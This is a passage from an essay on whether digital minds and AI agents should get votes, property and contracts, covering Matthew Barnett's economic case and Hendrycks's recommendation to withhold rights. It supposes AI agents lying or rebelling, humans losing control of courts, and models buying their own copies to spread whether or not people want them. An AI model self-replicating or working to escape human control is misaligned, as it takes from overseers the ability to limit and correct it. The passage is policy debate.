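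The main objection to such limits is that they would deny some minds freedoms that people consider basic. If a thousand copies have led separate lives for ten years and now disagree about politics, it is hard to justify making them share one vote. In ancient Rome, a similar dispute over new citizens' votes ended with an army entering the city. Digital minds with no votes at all would depend entirely on the goodwill of people who profit from their work.

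Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that AI agents with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and choose whom to work for. An agent that can get what it wants through trade has less reason to lie or rebel, and one with property has something to lose if it breaks the law.

Critics worried that free agents would soon be numerous enough to take most of the world's wealth. Barnett replied that more agents would mean more inventions, larger markets and more trade, so people alive today could become much richer even while their share of the total shrank. A family that owned 1 percent of an economy would be twice as rich if the economy grew tenfold and the family's share fell to 0.2 percent. He added that economists generally think population growth benefits the people already there, especially those who own capital.

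That may be true for people who own shares or land, but wages in England fell as the population recovered from plague. Copied workers could push pay down much faster if land or energy stayed scarce. Barnett's reply also depends on courts and police that can make AI agents respect human property, and humans may eventually lose control of the courts if their share of wealth and votes keeps falling.

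Hendrycks recommends giving AI systems no rights for several decades, because rights would make it harder for people to control which of them multiply. With property rights, a model could pay for its own copies, as Hanson expected emulations to do. Models that saved more money and spent it on copies would spread and displace the others. For the first time, a tendency to multiply would help a model spread whether or not people wanted more copies of it.
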